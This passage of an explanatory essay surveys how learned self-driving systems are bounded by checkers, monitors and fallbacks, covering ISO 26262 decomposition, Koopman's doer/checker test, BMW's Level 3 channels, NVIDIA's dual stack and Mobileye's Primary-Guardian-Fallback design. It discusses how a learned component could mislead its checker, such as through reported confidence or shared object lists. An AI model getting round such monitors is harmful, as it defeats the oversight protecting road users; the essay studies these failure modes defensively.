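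The physical limits are also assumptions. For the BMW tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that other vehicles brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared and that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. Cars can brake much harder on a dry road, and most joggers run faster than 2 metres per second. The review *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) notes that the size of the sets depends on how aggressive the designer believes other drivers are.

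*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) uses each vehicle's recent motion to estimate how it is being driven, then computes the occupancy set from that estimate instead of fixing such beliefs in advance. The set should be smaller for a steady driver, but even a steady driver can brake suddenly. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) deals with road users the car cannot see yet. It chooses a path using the most likely prediction and keeps a fallback that is safe under a conservative one, so the possibility of a hidden cyclist does not have to determine how the car normally drives.

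Pek and Althoff's proof depends on reliable detection, as the simplex theorem does. They assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. The checker can enlarge an obstacle's set to allow for an imprecise position, but it has no set to enlarge for a cyclist the car has missed.

### A fallback that does not need the network

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, include perception failures in the guarantee. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their design uses a neural network to estimate the vehicle's state, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, from camera images. The estimate may be wrong by any amount on unfamiliar images, so the fallback uses only simpler measurements, such as speed,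 which Sinha and colleagues assume are always accurate.

At every step the controller plans two paths. One is for carrying out the task, using the network's estimate. The other leads to a *recovery set*, where the vehicle can stay safe without the network, as a drone can once it has landed in a field. Both paths begin with the same action, so if the network fails at the next step, the vehicle can still follow the rest of the recovery path.

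Keeping the fallback available changes how the vehicle behaves before anything goes wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. It slowed on the near side, where it could still land safely, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A drone whose controller looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road.

A monitor triggers the switch to the fallback based on a score for how unfamiliar the images look. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor by recording runs in which they know the vehicle's true state and noting the score when the network's error first exceeds a tolerance. If a future failure arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the recorded ones. An alarm set to catch all but the lowest 5% of the recorded scores will therefore miss about 5% of such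 failures. A score that is a poor indicator of failure causes more false alarms but does not change this miss rate.

With *n* recorded failures and a chosen risk δ, the probability that the vehicle breaks a safety limit during a run is at most

δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + *D*,

where *D* measures how much failures in service differ statistically from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded failures, a δ of 5% and no such difference, the bound is 6%.

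Sinha and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxiing aircraft. They trained its network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they tested the monitor on 900 more. It missed no more failures than the bound allows, and it raised almost no false alarms even when they set the risk to 5%. With the risk at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback took over, the aircraft would have failed without it. In the rest, the stop was unnecessary, and the design cannot resume normal operation after a stop.

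Pek and Althoff's proof rules out every collision that the car would cause, as long as its premises hold, but it doesn't include a figure for how often they fail. Sinha and colleagues provide a figure for perception, but their method accepts some failures. The figure is also hard to make small, because a bound of one in a million per run requires about a million recorded failures. With fewer, the monitor would have to sound the alarm constantly. In addition, *D* is zero only if conditions in service match those in the recordings, and Sinha and colleagues note that it can't be tightly limited without further assumptions. The bound therefore offers little assurance in a kind of fog that the recordings do not contain.

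## The standards view: a low-integrity driver under a high-integrity checker

Althoff's group wants to certify the checker and leave the learned driver uncertified. A carmaker that tried this would have to justify it under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars. Its rule on *ASIL decomposition* appears to allow it.

### How a hazard gets its level

Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A to D. Higher levels require more rigorous design, analysis and testing. Below A is QM, for *quality management*. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a part rated QM requires no safety management, so a company's ordinary quality process is enough.

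Engineers set the level by rating each hazard on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- *Exposure* runs from E1 to E4 and rates how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm.
- *Controllability* runs from C1 to C3 and rates how hard it is for the driver or other people to avert the harm.

They then look up the level in a table, which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces. In this table, the level is D if the three numbers add up to 10, C if they add up to 9, B for 8, A for 7, and QM for anything lower.

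Suppose the hazard is that a driverless car fails to brake for a vehicle ahead. On a motorway this can kill (S3), cars follow other vehicles on almost every trip (E4), and nobody on board can step in (C3). The ratings add up to 10, so the safety goal "do not hit a vehicle ahead" gets ASIL D. If an attentive driver could easily brake instead, controllability would be C1 and the goal would get only ASIL B.

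Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) followed these steps for the US road safety regulator in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. They drew up 48 driving situations, considered several levels of automation, and assigned each hazard the highest integrity level that resulted. They note that a potentially fatal hazard may still get a low integrity level if it is rare or easy to control.

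A carmaker can also lower the level by restricting where the car drives. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* gives the example of keeping automated cars to sunny, dry regions, which reduces their exposure to snow. But no such restriction would reduce their exposure to vehicles ahead, because those are on every road.

### What decomposition permits

Decomposition replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, which may have lower integrity levels. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each new requirement must achieve the safety goal independently, and engineers must allocate the two requirements to sufficiently independent parts of the system. Otherwise, both keep the original level. *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), a presentation, adds that both parts must take on the same safe state, such as standing still.

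For a goal rated D, the standard permits three splits:

| Split | Level of the learned driver | Level of the checker |
|---|---|---|
| B(D) + B(D) | B | B |
| C(D) + A(D) | A | C |
| D(D) + QM(D) | QM | D |

The letter in brackets shows the level of the original goal, because engineers must still integrate and test the combined system to that level. They normally choose the split during design. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that chooses it at runtime, by verifying that redundant subsystems are independent and diverse and then configuring the monitoring and voting accordingly.

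Carmakers have long used decomposition to save money, since parts with lower integrity levels usually cost less to develop. It is more attractive still for a neural network, which may be unable to meet any level. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) write in *Connected Dependability Cage* that ISO 26262 presupposes a complete specification, which nobody can write for learned perception. Only the last split removes this obstacle, because it assigns QM to the network.

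*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that engineers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety if they have analysed and removed the causes that could make both it and the monitor fail. The monitor then takes over the component's integrity level, much as in aviation. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports the same argument for a "safety cage", a comparatively simple mechanism around a complex control function rated QM.

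### Doer and checker

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has done the most to develop this idea for automated cars. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions. They expected major difficulties in certifying the complex algorithms, but thought existing software safety methods could work for a system built this way.

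Koopman calls the two parts the *doer* and the *checker*. The doer may fail in any way, but the checker needs the full integrity level, because nothing else blocks a dangerous command.

To find out whether a design really works like this, Koopman suggests imagining that the doer is malicious and knows every detail of the system. If it could still cause a crash, it is relevant to safety and cannot have low integrity. Several plausible designs fail this test:

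- The checker trusts a regular "heartbeat" signal from the doer's computer. A timer may keep sending the signal after the driving software has crashed.
- The checker relies on the doer's list of nearby objects. A doer that has missed a truck will pass on a list without the truck.
- The checker tests for some dangers and leaves the rest to the doer.
- The doer can overrule the checker when it is confident that an action is safe.

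Designers are tempted by the last of these because simple checkers intervene needlessly. A checker that keeps a wide margin around every obstacle may stop the car from entering a narrow alley that it could safely drive through. Koopman argues that designers must either accept such interventions or build a more complex checker and develop all of it to the high integrity level.

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe another approach in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. Their checker draws its own map of the free space around the car. A final check, which they assume engineers can build to ASIL D, forwards a path only if it lies entirely inside that space. Because the checker locates obstacles less precisely than the doer, it rejects some safe paths. To prevent this, the design sends the checker's map to the doer, which then plans only within the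 space that both maps show as free.

Information now flows from the checker to the doer, so the doer cannot mislead the checker. A faulty map from the checker can only shrink the space available to the doer, so it cannot lead a working doer into an obstacle. Mehmed and colleagues proved by computer, in an abstract model, that the method removes needless interventions. The car may drive less comfortably, and an end-to-end policy would have to learn to take the map as an input and stay within the space it allows. The proof does not cover missed interventions. Mehmed and colleagues suggest addressing those through diverse design, certification and ASIL decomposition, but decomposition requires a checker that already catches the doer's errors.

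### From silence to a safe stop

A doer/checker pair on its own is *fail-silent*, meaning that it gives no command when the checker rejects one. That may be acceptable for a driver-assistance feature, because the driver is still steering, but it is dangerous in a driverless car. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second stopped steering on a bend with a radius of 500 metres and went straight, it would drift 0.8 metres sideways in less than a second, enough to leave the lane in the earlier example.

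A *fail-operational* system keeps enough control after a failure to reach a safe state. *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a US patent, gives the example of an aircraft, which must keep flying even if its autonomy fails. In its European counterpart, *A Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a primary unit provides normal operation and a secondary unit provides an alternative, such as a way to stop. A safety gate passes on the primary unit's output only if it is valid. The US patent also includes validating the secondary unit's output and previously stored output, so that the vehicle has something to follow if the newest plan is unusable.

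The secondary unit can be another doer with its own checker. This doer may also have low integrity as far as dangerous commands are concerned. But if both checkers reject their doers at once, the car again receives no commands, and a QM process sets no limit on how often that could happen. At least one way of stopping therefore has to be reliably available as well as safe. Instead of a second doer and checker, designers can use a simple fallback built to the full integrity level, which needs no checker.

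The fallback's task is easier than the learned driver's because it runs only briefly. A car braking from 30 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared stops in 7.5 seconds, and an unrelated second failure is unlikely in so short a time. But the fallback may already have failed unnoticed before it is needed, so the car has to test it regularly.

Aslam and colleagues build a fallback for perception. Several neural networks normally detect objects, and a voter excludes any whose results deviate too far from the others. If a monitor finds an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to a system without AI. This system groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by fixed rules about size and shape, such as treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. These rules are easier to verify than neural networks, but they can misjudge objects with unusual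 shapes.

### One goal, part by part

The earlier scene with the stopped truck shows what "do not hit a vehicle ahead" would require of each part under the D(D) + QM(D) split. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and its safe envelope begins 100 metres from the truck. An engineer might write these requirements:

| Part | Requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver | Plan paths that do not hit a vehicle ahead | QM(D) |
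| Checker's sensors and detection | Report any stopped vehicle in the lane by 100 metres, to within 5 metres | D(D) |
| Checker's logic and switch | Reject any path that leaves too little room to stop, and hand over within 0.1 seconds | D(D) |
| Backup controller | Keep to the lane and brake at 6 metres per second squared or more | D(D) |
| Brakes, steering and power supply | Reach full braking within 0.4 seconds, even after any single fault | D |

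With these figures, the car still stops 5 metres short of the truck if the checker's distance reading is 5 metres too long. The split also requires that no fault in the learned driver's computer, memory or power supply can disable the other parts.

Carmakers know how to build most of these parts, and ordinary brakes and steering already have to meet strict integrity levels. Detection is the difficult part, because engineers would have to show, with the rigour of ASIL D, that the checker detects every kind of vehicle at 100 metres in all the conditions the car drives in. The best detectors are neural networks, so the split has moved the original problem into the checker. The problem may be smaller there, because the checker only needs to know that something solid is in the lane, not what it is.

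### Errors without faults

A more basic objection is that decomposition deals with faults, but a learned driver often errs without one. For example, the network might mistake the side of a white truck for bright sky even though the computer is working, the code has no bugs, and the weights are unchanged since training. ISO (2018) limits Part 9 of the standard, which contains the decomposition rule, to hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" and excludes the system's nominal performance.

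Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. No current perception system can meet such a requirement every time, and more testing will always turn up new failures, yet ISO 26262 expects engineers to correct every error they find.

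A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these *functional insufficiencies*. It focuses on the situations that trigger them and requires developers to keep watching for new ones after the car is on sale. It has no ASILs, so a developer cannot offset a low level for the driver with a high one for the checker. From Level 3 upwards, where the human driver no longer has to watch the road, it suggests that developers set an acceptable risk for the vehicle and derive performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how to do this.

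Decomposition is still useful for showing that a crash in the learned driver's software will not disable the checker, but it does not show that the checker will detect a truck the learned driver has missed. Both might miss the truck because they share a shortcoming, even if neither has a fault, and engineers who look only for shared faults will not find it. An early abstract of *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) proposes widening the search to include such shortcomings.

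### The checker must cover the whole requirement

Because each part must achieve the safety goal by itself, a checker can take over only the requirements it fully covers. The checker in the table detects vehicles ahead. It does not prevent the learned driver from swerving into a cyclist, so the learned driver keeps its original integrity level for that hazard unless another checker covers it.

Unnecessary braking is also a hazard, and Werling and colleagues would give it its own safety goal and integrity level. If a false alarm could cause a serious rear-end crash, the checker has to meet demanding requirements on both missed and unnecessary interventions.

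Lane keeping with an attentive driver is a good example of the split. Werling and colleagues explain that a sudden extreme turn of the wheel is uncontrollable even for a driver with both hands on it, so preventing one requires ASIL D. A simple limit on steering force or speed can do this without sensing the road. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so the lane-following function is usually rated QM. The limiter therefore covers the entire ASIL D requirement, and engineers can test the lane-following function on the road against a target such as one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours.

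From Level 3 upwards this no longer works, because a gentle drift that nobody corrects also ends in a crash. To prevent it, the checker has to know where the lane is. Werling and colleagues conclude that safety then depends heavily on every component involved in detecting a dangerous situation and reacting to it.

### BMW's Level 3 system

Werling and colleagues developed their framework for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks away. A *comfort channel*, which combines data from all the sensors, normally drives the car. Other channels each use a single type of sensor to compute safety limits. If the car violates limits from at least two of these channels, it switches to a safe fallback path. Werling and colleagues note that the design strongly resembles a doer, checker and fallback.

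They explain the reasoning with a simplified example that does not use BMW's real figures. A vehicle stopped between two lanes sticks out into the car's path. This situation occurs once in 50 hours of driving and is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. If one in ten of the resulting collisions is fatal and the designers allow one death per billion hours from this situation, the system may fail in only one encounter in two million. Proving this directly would take about two million trials without a failure.

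The example system therefore uses three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a danger. If one channel misses the vehicle or detects one that is not there, the other two can outvote it. The designers can estimate each channel's failure rate from far fewer trials, though they have to account for causes of failure that affect several channels. For instance, radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background.

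In the example from BMW's engineers, the comfort channel is not responsible for avoiding this collision. But the three safety channels also use neural networks, trained on separate datasets, so the checker still relies on learned perception. Only the distance checks, the vote and the switch are simple, conventional logic.

Werling and colleagues say that ISO 26262 requires each of the three redundant channels to keep ASIL B. A channel may have a lower level only if it meets the original requirement by itself, and each of these channels will sometimes detect the vehicle too late or not at all. Werling and colleagues regard this rule as a limitation of the standard, because redundancy prevents an error in one channel from affecting the car.

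Their objection is to dividing the checker's own level among its channels. A carmaker could still give the comfort channel a low level, as long as the safety mechanism as a whole keeps the original one. But taken literally, the rule is a problem for any checker that depends on perception, because even three channels together will occasionally miss a vehicle. Werling and colleagues accept such misses if a simulation built from measurements of each component shows that the total risk is low enough.

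In the example, the first design fails this test. The simulation gives about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours from this one situation, while the human drivers in the example cause 0.15 per million hours in all situations combined. So a design can follow the ASIL B methods in every part and still be several times too dangerous. The designers cannot shorten the main delay in the sensor channels, because it filters out false detections. Instead of improving the checker, they limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, since vehicles tend to stick out when that lane is congested.

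Werling and colleagues write that monitoring of the cars on the road shows the real system performing as expected, but they publish no figures to support this.

### Standards for learned functions

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning and shifts the focus from code to training data and tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the learned component. It also recommends the same methods at every integrity level, so for the detection part in the table above, it does not explain what a neural network would need for ASIL D beyond what it would need for ASIL A.

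ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating whole automated driving systems at Level 3 and Level 4, where the car must reach a safe state without a driver's help.

UL 4600, whose primary author is Philip Koopman (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023), sets objectives and lets the developer choose how to meet them, but the developer has to present a structured argument, or *safety case* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). A developer may use a doer and checker, but has to argue that the checker is good enough instead of pointing to a permitted split.

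Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for such an argument about a monitored learned component. The template has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. It also lists *defeaters*, reasons to doubt a claim, which the developer has to answer. A defeater for the truck scene might be that rain blinds the learned driver and the checker at the same time. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems likewise relies on a safety case and audits of how the manufacturer manages safety.

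ISO listed Part 9 of ISO 26262 for revision in July 2024. Werling and colleagues want a new or revised standard to link each ASIL to a failure rate, as the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does for its own levels. They also want agreed assumptions for calculating how software faults and missed detections interact. Engineers could then judge a redundant channel by how much it reduces risk, even if it sometimes misses a vehicle.

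## The view that two full driving stacks should bound each other

The outputs of BMW's three sensor channels can be combined by voting because each is a yes-or-no decision on whether to brake. Much of driving cannot be reduced to such a decision. At a motorway fork, a car has to determine which way its lane goes, which vehicles ahead are in that lane, and whether its planned path leads onto the slip road or into the barrier. A checker that only measures distances cannot assess that path. It could with lane detection, object tracking and a map, but it would then contain most of the parts of a driving system.

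Some makers therefore build a second complete driving *stack*, the industry's term for all the software between the sensors and the steering. One stack is an end-to-end policy. The other uses the older design of separate modules whose inputs and outputs engineers can inspect. This second stack has enough information about the scene to check a planned path, and it can also drive the car, unlike a backup controller that only brakes.

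Makers that use two full stacks give up the main advantage of simplex, which is a core small enough to verify. Two stacks also resemble the multiple versions of one program that Sha argued against. The case for using them depends on whether software built in such different ways fails in different situations.

### The dual stack in the Mercedes CLA

NVIDIA sells this arrangement as DRIVE AV. Mercedes-Benz uses it in the CLA for MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from address to address under the driver's supervision. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails.

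The end-to-end stack draws on Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models. In Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described Alpamayo as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". NVIDIA plans to use the full model as a "teacher" in the cloud and eventually run smaller versions in cars, according to The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026). Results for the full model may therefore not hold for the smaller versions.

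The "classical" stack probably uses neural networks too. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes a development kit with modular software, in which a perception module combines deep learning with conventional signal processing and a separate planning module scores possible paths. The kit ran more than 20 neural networks at once. If the CLA's safety stack is based on this software, engineers can inspect its planning more easily than an end-to-end policy's, but its perception is also learned.

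At the CES trade fair in January 2026, Huang outlined how the car chooses between the stacks. A "policy and safety evaluator" goes back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when it is "not very confident", according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*.

This description leaves open how the evaluator measures confidence. In the scene with the stopped truck, the learned driver has missed the truck, so it may report high confidence in its path. An evaluator that relied on the network's own confidence would leave it in control. An evaluator that compared the network's path with the obstacles found by the classical stack would reject the path, provided that the classical stack had found the truck. Only this second kind of evaluator could pass Koopman's test of imagining a malicious doer, because a malicious network would report high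 confidence.

NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA system gives no rule for choosing between the two stacks and no figure for how often the classical stack takes over. It also does not mention the Safety Force Field, NVIDIA's earlier model for checking a planned action.

The FAA's question of why the safer system is only the backup also applies to the design Huang describes. NVIDIA credits the end-to-end stack with "humanlike decision-making" in complex traffic, so the likely answer is that the classical stack drives less well, perhaps by waiting too long at junctions. Using the classical stack as the backup would be reasonable if it took over only briefly, but the car would drive worse if it took over often.

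### What Halos covers

NVIDIA says it built the classical stack on Halos, which it announced in March 2025. Halos is the company's whole vehicle safety programme. It includes chips, software, design principles, an "algorithmic safety layer" and a laboratory that inspects other companies' products for NVIDIA's platform. The laboratory checks these products against standards including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board.

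Independent assessors have also examined parts of NVIDIA's system. TÜV SÜD certified version 6.0 of its operating system to ASIL D, and TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Like ASIL decomposition, these assessments mainly address faults, and they do not measure how often the classical stack detects a truck that the end-to-end stack has missed.

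NVIDIA also cites the CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. Soares writes in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025. The rating covers the whole car, including how well its structure and airbags protect people in a crash. NVIDIA writes only that active safety features, which help avoid or soften accidents, contributed to the result. A car could earn the same rating without a second driving stack, so the rating does not show whether the classical stack catches the end-to-end stack's mistakes.

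### Assistance in the CLA and driverless use in the S-Class

Few people could use the system in late 2026. Langness (2026) reports in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* that Mercedes began switching it on for selected customers in California in mid-November and planned to offer it across the United States by the end of 2027. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were due to receive it at the end of 2026, and that others in Germany could order it from the first half of 2027. Mercedes had already launched a system under the same name in China.

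This is a Level 2 system in both the United States and Germany, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. La Rocco notes that company representatives also called it "Level 2++", which is not a standard category.

The driver's presence changes what the second stack has to do. At Level 2, NVIDIA's safety report requires the system to detect a failure and return control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, the system must keep operating safely until the car reaches a *minimal-risk condition*, such as being stopped in a suitable place.

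According to Matta's *Mercedes bringt Point-to-Point-Fahrassistenz nach Deutschland*, the Mercedes system's computer performs up to 254 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA gives the same speed for a single Orin chip, so both stacks probably run on one chip. If that chip failed, only the driver would be left to steer.

Mercedes and NVIDIA are preparing a driverless version of the S-Class that they plan to offer through Uber. Soares writes that the design includes cameras, radar, lidar and redundant computers, and that it runs the end-to-end and classical stacks in parallel. These robotaxis are still planned, so experience with the supervised CLA is limited evidence of how the stacks would perform without human supervision.

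The driver also makes it harder to judge the stacks from the CLA's record on the road, because a low crash rate in supervised cars would be partly due to their drivers. During La Rocco's test ride through central Berlin, the car handled manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and yellow lane markings in roadworks without intervention. But it made one right turn slightly too briskly, and a cyclist had to swerve around it. The second stack did not prevent this, and an observer could not tell whether it had classified the turn as safe, failed to detect the cyclist, or flagged the turn without gaining control. Langness, who drove the system in San Francisco, thought it wise to leave the human responsible, given how parts of the test drive went.

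### Mobileye's case for separate systems

Mobileye also prefers redundant driving software but gives the end-to-end policy a smaller role. In their 2024 presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that such a policy can become reliable enough by itself. They include a network that outputs control commands directly, but only as one redundant component whose reliability may be low.

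One of their objections is that a policy trained to imitate people learns what drivers usually do, which is sometimes wrong. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without coming to a complete halt, so a good imitator will do the same. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz call this preferring the "common & incorrect" to the "rare & correct". A separately engineered system can contain an explicit rule to stop. Developers could also correct the habit through further training. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge this in the presentation when they compare the problem with language models, whose developers use human feedback to reward correct answers.

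Another objection concerns how a network combines its sensors. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate it with an artificial problem in which three sensors report the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with a small probability *ε*. The radar and lidar report the answer directly, while the camera reports it in a scrambled form that a network takes time *T* to learn to read.

If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and let the three vote, the error rate falls well below *ε*. But a single network trained on all three sensors soon learns to use the radar and lidar, then stays at an error rate of *ε* for about *T*/*ε*, where *T* is the time it would need to learn from the camera alone. The camera can improve the answer only when the radar and lidar disagree, so very few training examples teach the network to use it. If *ε* is one in a thousand, the network takes about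 a thousand times as long to learn to use the camera.

Mobileye's example proves that joint training can waste a sensor. It doesn't show how often this happens in real driving networks, which have far richer data than three yes-or-no signals. The example is still a good reason to train a second stack separately, because a stack trained alongside the first may learn to rely on whatever the first already does well.

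Mobileye applies this principle by dividing perception into a subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Within each subsystem, different algorithms perform critical tasks; for example, one recognises vehicles by their appearance, while another locates them by triangulating between cameras. Mobileye argues that the overall probability of missing an object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, so engineers can validate each subsystem against an easier target. The probabilities can be multiplied this way only if the subsystems' misses are independent.

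### Why three systems cannot vote on a path

Redundant systems need a rule for resolving disagreements. With three sensors, the most cautious rule is to brake whenever any one of them signals the need. This triples the rate of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025). A majority vote, as in BMW's example, avoids most of these false alarms.

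But a vote needs at least two systems to give the same answer. At the motorway fork, one system might propose staying on the motorway, another taking the exit, and the third stopping before the fork, so no proposal would have a majority. Averaging the first two would be worse than choosing either, because the path halfway between the motorway and the exit leads into the barrier.

Even systems that broadly agree rarely propose identical paths, so a designer would have to decide how similar two paths must be to count as one vote. Two different paths may also both be safe. If one system stays on the motorway and the other takes the exit, neither has necessarily made an error.

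The same problem affects perception. Mobileye gives lane geometry as its main example, because RSS treats a vehicle in the car's own lane differently from one in the next lane. If three systems locate the lane in three different places, they may also select different vehicles as the one the car must keep its distance from.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye replaces the vote with a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF), which works as follows:

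1. The Primary proposes an answer, such as a path or the position of the lane.
2. The Fallback independently produces its own complete answer to the same question.
3. The Guardian judges whether the Primary's answer is valid, without producing one of its own.
4. If the Guardian accepts the Primary's answer, the car uses it. Otherwise it uses the Fallback's.

Suppose that at the fork, the Primary proposes staying on the motorway and the Fallback proposes taking the exit. If the Guardian accepts the Primary's path, the car stays on the motorway, and the difference between the proposals doesn't matter. If the Guardian rejects it, the car takes the exit. The car doesn't follow a mixture of the two in either case.

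The design replaces the open question of where to drive with a yes-or-no question about one proposal. For decisions that are already yes-or-no, it gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree about braking, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which always matches one of them because there are only two possible answers.

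With paths, the possible outcomes are these:

| Primary's path | Guardian's verdict | Path the car follows | When that path is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Accepts | Primary's | Never |
| Good | Rejects by mistake | Fallback's | If the Fallback is also wrong |
| Bad | Rejects | Fallback's | If the Fallback is also wrong |
| Bad | Accepts by mistake | Primary's | Always |

The car follows a bad path only if at least two of the three parts are wrong at once. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz derive an error rate from this, assuming the parts fail independently.

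The table also shows that the Guardian never checks the Fallback's path. If the Guardian rejected every proposal, the Fallback would drive permanently with no checker, so needless interventions weaken protection as well as ride comfort. The Fallback must therefore be a system the maker would trust to drive, at least for a while. By contrast, Koopman's arrangement of two doers gives each its own checker.

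Mobileye explains what the Guardian decides, but not how it recognises a valid path. To judge a path through the fork, the Guardian needs to detect where the barrier is and determine which lanes lead where. Judging a path may be easier than planning one, because the Guardian need not compare every alternative. It still has to perceive much of the same scene, so the problem of verifying learned perception remains.

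Accounts of Mobileye's design differ on where in the software it applies. Mobileye's written account describes the Primary and Fallback as complete self-driving systems that each produce a path. In the presentation, they instead predict where the lane is, and Driving Vision News describes a PGF block that combines object tracks and map data. If the fusion happens before planning, a single planner may use the result, and an error in that planner would affect the car whichever lane estimate was chosen. Mobileye relies on RSS to catch planning errors.

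According to Driving Vision News, the safety architecture that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua announced in November 2024 leaves identifiable failures to ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road, and PGF covers rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce.

Mobileye therefore intends PGF to catch the errors that testing is least likely to find, so a test track can provide little direct evidence that it does.

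Redundancy is expensive. Mobileye said in early 2025 that its supervised system cost $2,000 to $2,500 and that a planned system for unsupervised motorway driving would cost $4,500 to $6,000. The difference includes extra sensors and computing power, which the planned system would need for more than the Guardian and Fallback.

Mobileye (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 in March 2026. Such a system is a company's set of processes for managing safety, so the recommendation does not measure how often a Guardian catches a bad path.

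### Other designs and the cost of disagreement

Several other companies combine a complex driver with a separate safeguard. Zoox runs a separate collision avoidance system, and Huawei surrounds its end-to-end system with what it calls a safety net. Aurora has one component propose manoeuvres and another rank them, subject to fixed rules. This avoids a vote, but the ranking component can choose only from the proposed manoeuvres, all of which may be unsafe.

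A maker could describe its arbitration as precisely as *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), an academic paper that gives the order in which a simulated car tries its options. A verifier first tests the command from the normal driving software. If the command fails, the car continues along its last planned path while that remains safe, then switches to a fail-safe path prepared earlier. The last resort is an emergency stop, which is not verified because no other option remains. In hand-made simulated scenarios, this design prevented collisions even when a driving component issued unsafe commands. The scenarios cannot show how the design would perform in traffic, but another team could examine the order and find a situation where it fails.

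Comparing two stacks directly is also difficult. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which reviews designs with several channels, points out that different perception systems disagree in many ways that don't matter. One may place a parked van slightly closer than the other does, or report a bush that the other ignores. If such differences trigger the fallback, the car will keep stopping unnecessarily.

Designers can reduce these interventions by combining the channels' maps of free space, an idea similar to one Mehmed and colleagues proposed for a checker. But *The Safety Shell* warns that this could entangle the development of the two channels. Engineers who keep adjusting one stack until it agrees with the other may remove useful disagreements along with the harmless ones. Two very different stacks are less likely to share a blind spot, but they will also disagree more often when neither has made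 a dangerous mistake.

### What would show that a second stack adds safety

Because NVIDIA's two stacks run in parallel, the company could record their disagreements on every drive without letting the classical stack intervene each time. Makers seldom publish such records. An override count alone would be ambiguous, since a low count might mean that the learned driver is good or that the classical stack misses the same things.

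Engineers would have to classify the overrides, as Pek and Althoff did with the 101 paths that their checker rejected. Finding dangerous paths that the second stack accepted would be harder. Crashes and human drivers' interventions would reveal some of them. Engineers could find more by replaying recorded scenes in simulation, or by deliberately using a badly trained network, as Cofer's team did with the taxiing aircraft.

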